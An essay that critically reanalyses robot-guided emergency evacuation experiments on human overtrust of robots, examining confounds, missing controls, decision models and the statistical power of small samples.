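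The test would not separate the robot's own authority from the information people thought it had. To separate them, the researchers could tell half of each group that the robot was connected to the building's fire sensors, and the other half that it always pointed the same way. If people follow the robot for its information, those told that it always pointed the same way should follow it less.

The results from the group that heard nothing about the robot would be the hardest to interpret, because those participants might still assume that the building's management had approved it. The researchers could ask participants afterwards who they thought had put it there. They could also add a group that read a notice describing the robot as a student club's project, so that participants would know whose it was but have no obvious reason to think its owners knew about fire exits.

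Booth and colleagues' dormitory experiment includes a rough version of this comparison. Nobody introduced their robot, and people who were alone let it in far more often when it carried cookies from the invented delivery company than when it had no disguise. The company's name gave the robot a sponsor and the cookies gave it an understandable errand, so the experiment cannot show which of them led people to let it in. In the smoke experiment, participants may likewise have inferred from the sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" both what the robot was for and that someone had approved it. Each group in the new test would therefore need two versions of the robot, one with the sign and one without.

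## Whether participants saw a better way out

A sign or a respected sponsor can make a robot's directions more convincing, but how convincing they need to be depends on the person's other options. When Robinette described the two exits in his WUSF interview, the presenter asked how many people had followed the robot "despite a pretty obvious alternative". The presenter had just heard the building described, though, and the entrance may not have been an obvious alternative to someone opening a door onto a smoky hallway.

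Participants may not have noticed the entrance, or may have thought it less safe than the robot's exit. In the researchers' framework, following a guide counts as trust only if the person recognises an alternative, so someone who never thought of the entrance did not trust the robot in that sense. Someone who thought of the entrance and rejected it did trust the robot, but perhaps no more than was warranted.

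The researchers seem to have come to this explanation late. It is not in The Christian Science Monitor's list of explanations from their 2016 paper, and Wagner and colleagues raised it two years later.

### The view from the meeting room

When participants opened the door, they saw smoke and a lit-up robot pointing to a back exit. Robinette told WUSF that exit signs marked the entrance but not the back exit. Anyone following the signs would have gone back the way they came, and only the robot gave participants a reason to try the back exit.

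In his slides, Wagner wrote "Few noticed exit sign", without giving a number, and added that participants focused on the robot and said they trusted it. The slides include no answers from participants about whether they felt they had a choice. Their statements of trust don't settle this, because a person can sincerely say they trusted a guide without having considered leaving on their own.

Participants who missed the sign could still have remembered the entrance and left through it, since they had all walked in that way earlier in the session. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment by Benthorn and Frantzich in which people in a simulated emergency preferred to leave by the main entrance. The missed signs therefore explain the result only if the smoke and the robot also kept people from thinking of the way back.

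People can notice other exits and still follow a robot. In an early computer simulation that Robinette and colleagues describe, 15 volunteers each went through seven evacuations, some with a robot and some without. All 15 followed the robot the first time. Many thought it had chosen an exit farther away than necessary, and some noticed it passing nearer exits and signs. The researchers called this simulation simple and low-stress, so the volunteers probably had more attention to spare than people in real smoke.

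The detour may have made the entrance harder to find. People the robot had led into the wrong room and round in circles may have lost track of the way back, while the Efficient group, led straight to the meeting room, only had to retrace a short route. The robot's mistake would then have lowered people's confidence in their own sense of direction as well as in the robot, and they might have needed a guide more than the Efficient group did. This could not happen in the on-screen version, where people had the marked exit in clear view.

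### When a worse guide is still the better choice

A participant who remembered the entrance still had to decide whether it was safer than the robot's exit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone first gives the robot's exit a 0.9 chance of being safe, then lowers this to 0.6 after the robot gets lost on the way to the meeting room. They give the smoky entrance a 0.4 chance of being safe.

The participants' confidence in the robot has fallen by a third, to 0.6, but its exit is still a better choice than the entrance, at 0.4. They should leave by the entrance only if their confidence in the robot falls below 0.4.

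Suppose a participant puts the chance that the robot knows the way out at 0.9, then lowers it to 0.6 after seeing the robot get lost. The odds have fallen from 9:1 to 3:2, so the participant has treated getting lost as six times as likely for a robot that doesn't know the way out as for one that does. For the chance to fall to 0.4, or odds of 2:3, getting lost would have to be 13.5 times as likely, which would make it very strong evidence against the robot.

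A researcher who records only which exit the participant uses will miss any loss of trust that stays above the switching point. How much the researcher can see depends on how safe the entrance looks, as these invented cases show:

| Chance the entrance is safe | Person who puts the robot at 0.9 | Person who puts the robot at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Follows | Follows |
| 0.75 | Follows | Leaves by the entrance |
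| 0.95 | Leaves by the entrance | Leaves by the entrance |

The two people's trust differs by the same amount in every row, but they behave differently only when the entrance looks safer than following a bad guide and less safe than following a good one. If the smoke made the entrance look dangerous enough, the Circuitous group could have lost a good deal of trust and still followed the robot. For all 13 to follow it, though, each person's trust had to stay above the level at which they would have chosen the entrance instead.

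In their 2015 technical report on the mazes, Robinette and colleagues treated trust in the robot as binary. They argued that many important decisions, such as whether to ride in an autonomous car, leave little middle ground. Getting into the car is a yes-or-no decision, but two passengers can get in with very different degrees of confidence.

### The researchers' own numbers

Robinette and colleagues had worked through a similar decision in 2013, three years before they presented the smoke experiment. They set out an evacuee's choice as an outcome matrix, a table that gives the value of each action for each thing the robot might do. The values are idealised estimates, not measurements:

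| | Robot guides safely | Robot does not guide safely |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot | 0 | −20 |
| Ignore the robot | −5 | −5 |

The −5 is the penalty for searching for an exit without help, and the −20 is the harm of staying in the disaster area. The researchers thought following a good guide was better than finding the exit alone because it spares a frightened person a series of decisions, such as whether a stairwell is safe.

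If p is the chance that the robot guides safely, following has an expected value of −20 × (1 − p). This equals −5 at the switching point, where p is 0.75. A person who estimates p at 0.9 expects −2 from following and should follow, while a person who estimates it at 0.6 expects −8 and should ignore the robot. With these values, the participant in the invented example would have lost enough trust to go to the entrance, as the researchers expected people to do in the smoke.

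But the matrix treats ignoring the robot as a nuisance with a fixed penalty. Suppose instead that ignoring it means walking through smoke to an entrance that has a 0.4 chance of being safe, and that the penalty for being wrong is also 20 there. Ignoring the robot then has an expected value of −20 × 0.6, or −12. Following at 0.6 has an expected value of −8, so it is now the better choice, and the switching point falls to 0.4. Whether the same fall in trust changes what people do therefore depends on what is assumed about the entrance.

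The 2013 paper also describes how the matrix would change for particular evacuees. Someone whose family is still inside has more to lose by following the robot. Another evacuee may see no risk in following it, suspect it of deceiving them, or feel sure of their own plan. None of these changes, as described, makes ignoring the robot more dangerous.

A later paper by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies*, came closer. It proposed giving a person three matrices, for the danger in the surroundings, the robot's appearance and the robot's behaviour. The robot would weight each matrix by its importance and add them together to predict whether the person would accept its guidance. The paper gives no numbers, but as an invented example, if ignoring the robot were worth −5 in the behaviour matrix and −19 in the surroundings matrix, and only those two counted, weights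 of 0.5 each would give −12. The paper states that more danger in the surroundings, such as alarms and smoke, should generally make people more likely to follow. By that reasoning, the smoke meant to make the test realistic also made participants more likely to keep following a faulty robot.

None of this shows that participants made such a calculation or thought the entrance was dangerous. But some people in the online mazes did compare a poor guide with the alternative, and kept a bad robot because they thought it was better than going alone.

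### Six people and a dark room

The Incorrect Guidance condition tests this explanation because the robot's route, into a dark and blocked room, looked bad when participants had to choose. If they were comparing routes, most should have gone back to the entrance, but only two of the six may have done so. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* states in its abstract that the majority did not "choose to safely exit the way they entered". This wording assumes that participants saw the entrance as an option and thought it was safe.

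Two of the six went into the dark room. Their choice is hard to explain as a comparison of routes, because they would have had to judge the entrance worse than a room with no visible way out. They may have thought there was a door behind the furniture, or been more afraid of smoke than of the dark. A simpler explanation is that they never thought of the entrance, although a wish to complete the task would explain their behaviour just as well.

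Two others stayed beside the robot and did not follow its directions. They had apparently rejected its route without choosing another, as one would expect of people who saw no better way out. But they may equally have been waiting for the robot to correct itself or for a researcher to appear.

The remaining two did neither, and were probably among those who went to the experimenter at the front door. They show that participants could find the entrance and that the smoke did not deter everyone from using it. When the robot's route looked plausible, nobody in the main comparison went to the entrance. A few people therefore seem to have switched once the robot's route looked bad enough, as the decision example predicts.

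The outcome matrix has no row for waiting, so the people who stood still do not fit it. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) lists not leaving at all, freezing, and blindly complying with obviously incorrect information among the ways people may react in an emergency. Six people are too few to show how common each reaction is, but following and leaving clearly do not cover everything they did.

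### A crowd running the other way

Later experiments at Penn State, where Wagner moved after Georgia Tech, gave people something other than the robot to follow. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, 480 people recruited online moved through a simulated office, with 60 assigned to each of eight conditions. A robot guided them to a meeting room, either directly or after a figure eight around an office. They then had 40 seconds to get out. The robot directed them to the right, and in half of the conditions a crowd of animated figures ran to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

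In some conditions a robot travelled with the participant to the exit, and in others stationary robots pointed people from one to the next. Only 2% followed the stationary robots away from a crowd if the first robot had made no mistake, and 3% if it had, while between 87% and 90% ran with the crowd. When a robot that had made a mistake offered to lead people all the way, 12% followed it and 78% followed the crowd. When the robot that travelled with people had made no mistake, 45% followed it, the largest share in any of these conditions.

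A mistake also mattered more when there was a crowd. Without a crowd, a mistake reduced the share who followed the travelling robot from 75% to 60%, a drop of 15 points. With a crowd, it reduced the share from 45% to 12%, a drop of 33 points. This is the pattern to expect if people put up with a bad guide until they see something better. The paper does not test the difference between the two drops, and by a rough calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

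In pilot studies, 64% of people rated the robot's figure eight as bad guidance. In the main experiment, 60% of participants who saw it with no crowd followed the robot. If they judged it as the pilot participants did, at least 24% of them thought the robot was a bad guide and followed it anyway, because the two figures add up to 124%.

Together with the earlier results, these make a suggestive series:

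| Experiment | Alternative to the robot | Followed after good guidance | Followed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen forerunner | Marked exit in clear view | 71% | 24% |
| Penn State, travelling robot | Crowd running to another exit | 45% | 12% |
| Penn State, travelling robot | Another exit, out of sight | 75% | 60% |
| Smoke experiment | Entrance, through smoke | 100% | 100% |

The robot's earlier mistake made less difference in experiments where the alternative was harder to see or less inviting. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the stationary robots at Penn State do not fit the pattern. Only about a quarter of people followed them, even though the robots had made no earlier mistake and had no crowd competing with them. The smoke robot also stood still and pointed, so the lack of a competing cue cannot by itself explain why everyone in the main comparison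 followed it.

People also responded when the robot gave them a reason to prefer its exit. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran the hardest case for the travelling robot again, with an earlier mistake and a crowd running the other way. They recruited 240 people and added one of four on-screen messages:

| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
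|---|---|
| None (from the earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Asks the person to follow | 22% |
| Asks, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Asks, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Asks, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages produced a statistically significant increase over no message in the number of participants who followed the robot. When the robot announced that it was an emergency robot, much as the smoke robot's sign did, still fewer than a third of participants followed it if a crowd went another way. With the claim about the closest exit, almost as many followed the robot as followed the crowd, although the exits were equally far away. In a second experiment, a longer explanation persuaded no more people and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

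In the surveys for the four messages, about 47% of participants said they had chosen the robot's guidance once the emergency began, but only about 30% ended up in its corridor. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds. Wagner acknowledges in his 2021 review that people may do this, and that recordings of their movements often conflict with their own accounts. Recordings of pauses, glances and changes of direction in the smoky hallway could also reveal doubts that can't be seen from the choice of exit alone.

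These simulations show that a strong rival cue can draw people away from a robot on a screen, but they are weaker evidence about behavior in a real building, because participants faced a countdown and no physical danger. The conditions without a crowd also came from a separate run of the experiment, and the paper compares them with the crowd conditions only descriptively. Nayyar and Wagner add that a crowd running at a steady speed to an unseen exit is unlikely, because people in most emergencies are confused at first and look for information. A crowd that seems to know where to go is also a much more persuasive cue than an exit sign in smoke.

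### The missing comparisons

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* says that the group's earlier work definitely demonstrated a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots, but acknowledges that "many factors were left unexplored". One of these is what people would have done in the same hallway without the robot.

Testing this would require a control group that left the same meeting room and entered the same smoke without a robot. Few of them would probably find the back exit, which was unmarked and unfamiliar. If nearly all of them left through the entrance, it would be hard to argue that the original participants did not know about that route or thought it impassable. If many hesitated, went back into the room or looked for another door, the original participants may have followed the robot simply because they saw no better way out. The comparison would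 measure how much the robot changed people's routes, but not whether they followed it out of trust.

Another group of participants could see a lit arrow in the robot's place, as bright as the robot and pointing to the same exit. If everyone followed the arrow too, the experiment would have shown that people go where a conspicuous emergency sign points, and there would be little reason to call the result overtrust of robots. To match the Circuitous condition, similar arrows would first have to send people to the wrong room. Wagner describes design studies in which the research group compared signs with arm gestures, but the signs were mounted on robots. Those studies also measured how well people understood the directions, not whether they would follow them in an emergency.

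Human guides would provide a different baseline. Schneier wondered how the robot would compare with someone in a hazmat suit, someone in a business suit and a panicky student. If people followed a human who had got lost earlier as readily as they followed the robot, their behaviour might still be unwise, but it would not come from a special faith in machines. The comparison would need to take place in a building, because people may not act as they imagine they would. Robinette and colleagues cite research by Bickman in which people complied more with someone in an official uniform than with someone in ordinary clothes, but tended to react badly when asked to imagine such requests.

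The researchers would also need to make the two exits comparable, for example by keeping smoke away from both routes, marking both doors and making them visible from the meeting room. They could then vary the smoke on the entrance side to find out how dangerous the entrance had to look before people preferred a bad guide. If people in the Circuitous group left by the entrance at smoke levels that still deterred the Efficient group, that would be evidence that the detour had lowered their trust, even though both groups followed the robot in the original smoke.

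The later experiment in a real building partly provides this comparison. In Nayyar and Wagner's description, participants who heard the smoke alarm could leave the way they had come or follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit. They mention no smoke between the participants and the entrance, yet *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* reports that about 95% followed the robot. So nearly everyone can follow a robot even without smoke at the entrance. But the robot made no earlier mistake in the set-up they describe, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with a clear way back would also follow a robot that had just led them in circles.

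## What 42 participants can rule out

The main comparison in the smoke experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the robot's earlier failure changed the number of people who followed it. Even with a thousand participants, that comparison could not have shown why people followed the robot.

### The margin of error on 26 out of 26

All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, but that does not mean everyone would. If 90% of people would follow it, a sample of 26 would still contain no refusals about one time in 15.

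Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The exact interval for a proportion, which suits small samples, excludes any rate so low that a result at least as high as the observed one would happen less than 2.5% of the time. It also excludes any rate so high that a result at least as low would be that rare. When all n people follow the robot, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is the rate L for which Lⁿ = 0.025. For 26 people, L is the 26th root of 0.025, or about 86.8%.

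| Group | Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both main groups together | 26 of 26 followed | 87% to 100% |
| Efficient or Circuitous alone | 13 of 13 followed | 75% to 100% |
| Broken Robot | 5 of 5 followed | 48% to 100% |
| Incorrect Guidance | 4 of 6 followed or stood by the robot | 22% to 96% |
| Incorrect Guidance | 2 of 6 went into the dark room | 4% to 78% |

The very high rates of following in the main comparison are not a fluke, but the results from the smaller groups are much less certain. Five out of five people followed a robot that an experimenter had called broken, yet the same result could come from a population in which just over half would refuse. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* bases its statement about the majority in the Incorrect Guidance condition on four people out of six. The interval for that result runs from 22% to 96%,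 so it gives little idea of what most people would do.

The intervals also depend on whom the researchers counted. Including the two people who never left the meeting room gives 26 of 28, with an interval from 76% to 99%.

### How large an effect the failure could have had

The two main groups differed in whether the robot had got lost on the way in. With 13 people in each group, Fisher's exact test is the natural way to test whether this mattered. It holds the total number of refusals fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as observed.

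Since nobody in the Efficient condition refused, at least five of the 13 people in the Circuitous condition had to refuse for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. If there had been four refusals, the probability of all four landing in the Circuitous group by chance would have been 13/26 × 12/25 × 11/24 × 10/23, or 4.8%. The two-sided test doubles this to 9.6%, because all four could equally have landed in the other group. With five refusals, the two-sided probability would have been 3.9%.

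How likely that was depends on how much the failure really put people off. These figures assume that everyone follows a robot that has made no mistake:

| True rate of following after the failure | Chance of a significant difference | Chance that all 13 follow anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, as in the on-screen forerunner | Over 99.9% | About 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 87% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 70% | 35% | About 1 in 100 |
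| 80% | 10% | About 1 in 18 |
| 90% | 0.6% | About 1 in 4 |

The experiment would very probably have detected an effect if the failure had halved the rate of following, as bad guidance did in the emergency maze, but it had only a one in ten chance of detecting one if the failure had stopped just one person in five from following.

The last column is more useful now that the result is known. The data rule out a large effect of the earlier failure on whether people followed the robot, because a true rate much below 75% would hardly ever produce 13 followers out of 13. A modest effect is still possible. A fall from 100% to 85% fits the result reasonably well, and in a building with 400 occupants it would mean 60 more people ignoring the robot.

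The four people missing from the main comparison, two of whom the researchers removed for what Ubergizmo (2016) calls "unrelated reasons", could not have changed this conclusion much. If all four had been in the Circuitous condition and counted as refusals, the comparison would have been 13 of 17 against 13 of 13. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

Detecting a modest effect would have taken a much larger experiment, with a separate staged fire for each participant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100% to 80%, the researchers would have needed about 39 people in each group. For a fall to 90%, they would have needed about 78 in each.

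### When nearly everyone follows

A small effect on following does not imply a small effect on trust. When nearly everyone in every group follows the robot, the rate of following cannot be used to detect differences in trust between the groups, a problem called a ceiling effect.

The on-screen results give some idea of how large an effect a ceiling could hide. Suppose willingness to follow the robot varies along a bell curve, and everyone above a certain cut-off follows. In the earlier on-screen experiment, the detour reduced the share of people who followed the robot from 71% to 24%. That corresponds to moving the whole curve down by about 1.26 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out the curve is).

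If something about the building, such as the smoke or the robot's physical presence, had raised the starting rate to 99%, moving the curve down by the same amount would reduce following only to 86%. There would still be about a one-in-seven chance that all 13 people followed. With a starting rate of 99.9%, following would fall to 97%, and the chance that all 13 followed would be nearly two in three.

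The robot's mistake may therefore have reduced people's willingness to follow by as much in the building as it did on screen, without pushing many of them to switch exits. This assumes that willingness follows a bell curve, and if the starting rate of following had been lower, the same shift would probably have produced some refusals. The experiment shows that the failure did not drive many people in the Circuitous condition to the other door, but it cannot establish that they "didn't care" about it.

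### The Penn State experiment

The larger experiment that Wagner's group published in 2023 has the same problem. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* reports that 95.28% of people followed a robot to a less familiar exit after a surprise smoke alarm.

Although 112 people took part, 101 out of 106 is the only result from 112 or fewer people that gives this percentage. Another paper from the group, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, apparently describes the same experiment and gives 114 as the number recruited. So the researchers seem to have recruited 114 people, tested 112 and counted 106 in the result. Even if the six uncounted people had all refused to follow the robot, the rate would still be 90%.

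For 101 out of 106, the exact interval runs from 89% to 98%. It should be somewhat wider because some participants evacuated in groups. If one member follows the robot and the others go along, their choices are not independent evidence.

The second paper concentrates on 14 people who each evacuated alone with a single robot, the arrangement most like the smoke experiment. Twelve of them (86%) followed the robot, with a confidence interval from 57% to 98%. That range is too wide to show that people on their own were less willing to follow, but the two who didn't follow show that refusing was possible in a set-up where nearly everyone complied.

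If only five of 106 people refused, the experiment can hardly show what makes people refuse. Even if the 106 were split evenly between two versions of the robot and all five refusals came from one version, the most lopsided result possible, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 5.7%, just short of significance.

Other measures could vary more than the choice of exit. The researchers compared two approaches to designing evacuation robots and found that people got out faster when several robots shared the job, though the time people waited before setting off did not differ. Timing people's hesitation at the door in the smoke experiment might likewise have shown a difference between the Efficient and Circuitous groups, even though both went the same way.

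The Penn State experiment also cannot show overtrust, at least with the set-up described in the second paper. The robot had made no mistakes that would merit distrust, and it guided people to a real exit. Standard signs marked both that exit and the entrance. It would be good for fire safety if 95% of people followed a working guide.

The experiment most resembles the Efficient condition, but with more participants. It gives stronger evidence that nearly everyone will follow a robot that has made no mistakes, but it had no group like the 13 people who had just followed a robot in circles.

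### Why more participants would not supply the reason

If the Georgia Tech researchers had run 130 people in each main group instead of 13, and all 260 had followed, the lower limit for each group would have risen from 75% to 97%. The failure could then have put off very few people at most, but the reason they followed would be as unclear as before.

Comparing two groups can show only the effects of things that differ between them. Both groups had the same instructions, met the same researchers and opened the same door onto the same smoke. If the instruction to follow the robot made people follow it, it did so in both groups. Schneier's readers pointed to other things the groups shared. David E. objected that the researchers had put smoke between the participants and the entrance, when people learn all their lives not to walk into smoke. Roger thought the robot's upper lights threw glare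 in people's faces while its lower ones lit only a small patch of floor, so they may have followed it because they could see nothing else. Adding more participants under the same conditions would not test either explanation.

A likelihood comparison makes the point more exactly. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability it gives to what actually happened, and the ratio of two likelihoods measures how far the result favours one explanation over the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overtrust and each of its rivals predict that 97% of people will follow in both groups:

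| Explanation | Efficient | Circuitous | Chance that all 26 follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overtrust the robot | 97% | 97% | 45% |
| They set the earlier failure aside | 97% | 97% | 45% |
| They do what the study seems to want | 97% | 97% | 45% |
| They doubt the danger and see no reason to refuse | 97% | 97% | 45% |
| They trust the experimenters behind the robot | 97% | 97% | 45% |
| They see no better way out | 97% | 97% | 45% |
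| The failure puts off a few people | 97% | 80% | 3.7% |
| The failure puts off many people | 97% | 50% | 0.008% |

The result is about 5,500 times as likely under any of the first six explanations as under the last, and about 12 times as likely as under the milder version. It is exactly as likely under each of the first six, so someone who thought overtrust twice as likely as politeness before reading the paper should still think so afterwards. A mixture in which some people were polite and others saw only the robot also predicts 97%, so it fits the result equally well.

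With 260 followers out of 260, all six likelihoods would shrink by the same factor, and the ratios between them would stay at 1.

The calculation would come out differently if the explanations predicted slightly different rates. If overtrust predicted 98% and politeness 95%, the evidence from 26 followers would favour overtrust by 2.2 to 1, and the evidence from 260 would favour it by more than 3,000 to 1. But neither explanation is nearly that precise. Nobody can work out whether politeness would make 95% or 98% of people follow the robot, so the apparent support would come entirely from the numbers someone had chosen.

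An experiment can distinguish between the rival explanations only if it changes something they disagree about. Chelloveck, another of Schneier's readers, bet that an LED sign blinking "THIS WAY" would get exactly the same results as the robot. An explanation based on faith in robots need not predict that, and testing it would not take a huge sample. If replacing the robot with a sign halved the number of people who took the back exit, two groups of 13 would have the same 87% chance of detecting the difference. The missing controls limit what the Georgia Tech experiment can show about people's reasons much more than its size does.

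### What the exploratory groups add

The three exploratory conditions changed something other than the robot's performance on the way in, but they were not part of the planned main comparison. Wagner's slides indicate that the researchers added them afterwards to look for something that would stop people from following the robot.

If researchers try three changes that make no real difference, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to matter, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will. A result found by trying several changes therefore needs to be stronger than usual to be equally convincing evidence.

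The strength of the Incorrect Guidance result depends on whether standing beside the robot counts as following it. All 26 people in the main comparison went where the robot pointed, but only two of the six people in this condition did. By Fisher's test, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.04% of the time, or about 0.1% after multiplying by three to allow for the three attempts. If the two people who stood beside the robot count as followers, the probability is 3%, or 9% after the same correction, which is no longer significant.

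Because these groups came later, other changes in the meantime, such as campus gossip about the smoke, could also have contributed. But gossip seems unlikely to have made four out of six people avoid a dark room full of furniture.

Unlike the main 26, these six people provide evidence against any account in which people simply obey the robot, whether out of blind trust, politeness or deference to the experimenters. If 80% of people went wherever the robot pointed, the chance of exactly two in six doing so would be only 1.5%, compared with 33% if a third of people did. Milder versions, in which people obey as long as the direction looks reasonable, are still consistent with the result.

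### One campus and one building

The confidence intervals describe sampling error, the uncertainty that would remain if the researchers had drawn participants at random from the population they wanted to study. The participants were instead volunteers at Georgia Tech, mostly students. An interval from 87% to 100% therefore applies to people like these volunteers, and the rate among residents of a high-rise apartment block could lie outside it.

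According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers suggested that young university students may trust technology more than other people do. That is plausible, but students at an engineering school may also have seen more robots break, which could make them less trusting. Nobody knows the direction or size of the bias.

The participants also complicate the comparison with the earlier on-screen experiment, in which the detour had a large effect. Its 114 participants were online workers, with an average age of 31.8 according to Wagner's slides, while those in the building were mostly students on the researchers' own campus. This could explain part of the difference in results.

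The Penn State researchers recruited more widely, through an online study-finder as well as fliers and announcements at a university. The 14 people who evacuated alone were aged 20 to 65, with an average age of 28.5. The researchers excluded their close acquaintances and anyone who had taken part in their earlier studies, which should have reduced the number of people who knew what to expect.

The Georgia Tech researchers tested all 42 participants in one building with one robot design. Testing more people under those conditions would not have shown how much the layout or the robot's design mattered, because the sample would still have included only one of each. A shorter hallway, an entrance visible from the meeting room, or a different robot might have produced quite different behaviour.

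### Repeating the experiment with a faulty robot

In his 2021 review, Wagner named only one evacuation experiment from outside his own group's research that tested a physical robot with human subjects. In that 2015 study, by Boukas and colleagues, the robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. The study is not a replication, because its purpose was to speed up an evacuation and Wagner doesn't describe the robot as having failed first. But it does show that people don't always follow a robot's guidance.

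Wagner also wrote that his group had tested its earlier simulations with physical experiments, "with mixed results". He argued that findings from simulations need support from real-world experiments, because researchers cannot assume that people in a laboratory will behave as they would in an emergency. By that standard, the smoke experiment is much more useful than one would expect from a study with 42 participants, and repeating it would be more useful than running more online maze experiments.

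Wagner's slides list the dormitory experiment by Booth and colleagues as a "follow up study", but the people its robot asked for help had not seen it fail at anything before.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* describes an experiment by the group, under way in 2022, in which a robot makes two obvious navigation errors during a virtual tour of a building and another during a simulated attack by a gunman. Eye-tracking can record whether participants notice the exit signs, whereas the smoke experiment relied on what people remembered. The researchers expected participants to follow the robot even when it was unreliable. They also planned to run the experiment on two campuses and compare the results with physical experiments.

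The same paper states that people tend to follow a robot in emergencies "regardless of the prior mistakes it has made", citing the smoke experiment and Nayyar and colleagues' on-screen study of explanations. In the on-screen study, fewer than half of the participants followed the faulty robot even when it gave its most persuasive message, so that study is poor support for the idea that the mistake doesn't matter.

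None of these studies repeats the Circuitous condition with real smoke in a real building. The 2023 Penn State paper mentions preliminary results from exploratory studies that may have included a failing robot, and a less prominent group may have run a similar test. Otherwise, the evidence that people will follow a faulty robot through a physical emergency comes mainly from the 29 people who saw one fail at Georgia Tech.

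Roboticists still treat overtrust as an established danger. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists among the technical risks of robot guides that people "might blindly follow a malfunctioning robot into danger", and gives this as one reason to design robots that keep out of evacuees' way instead of leading them. Penn State's *CAREER* project, which has $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation and runs until May 2027, is studying how ambiguous situations and recent experiences with a robot affect people's trust in it.
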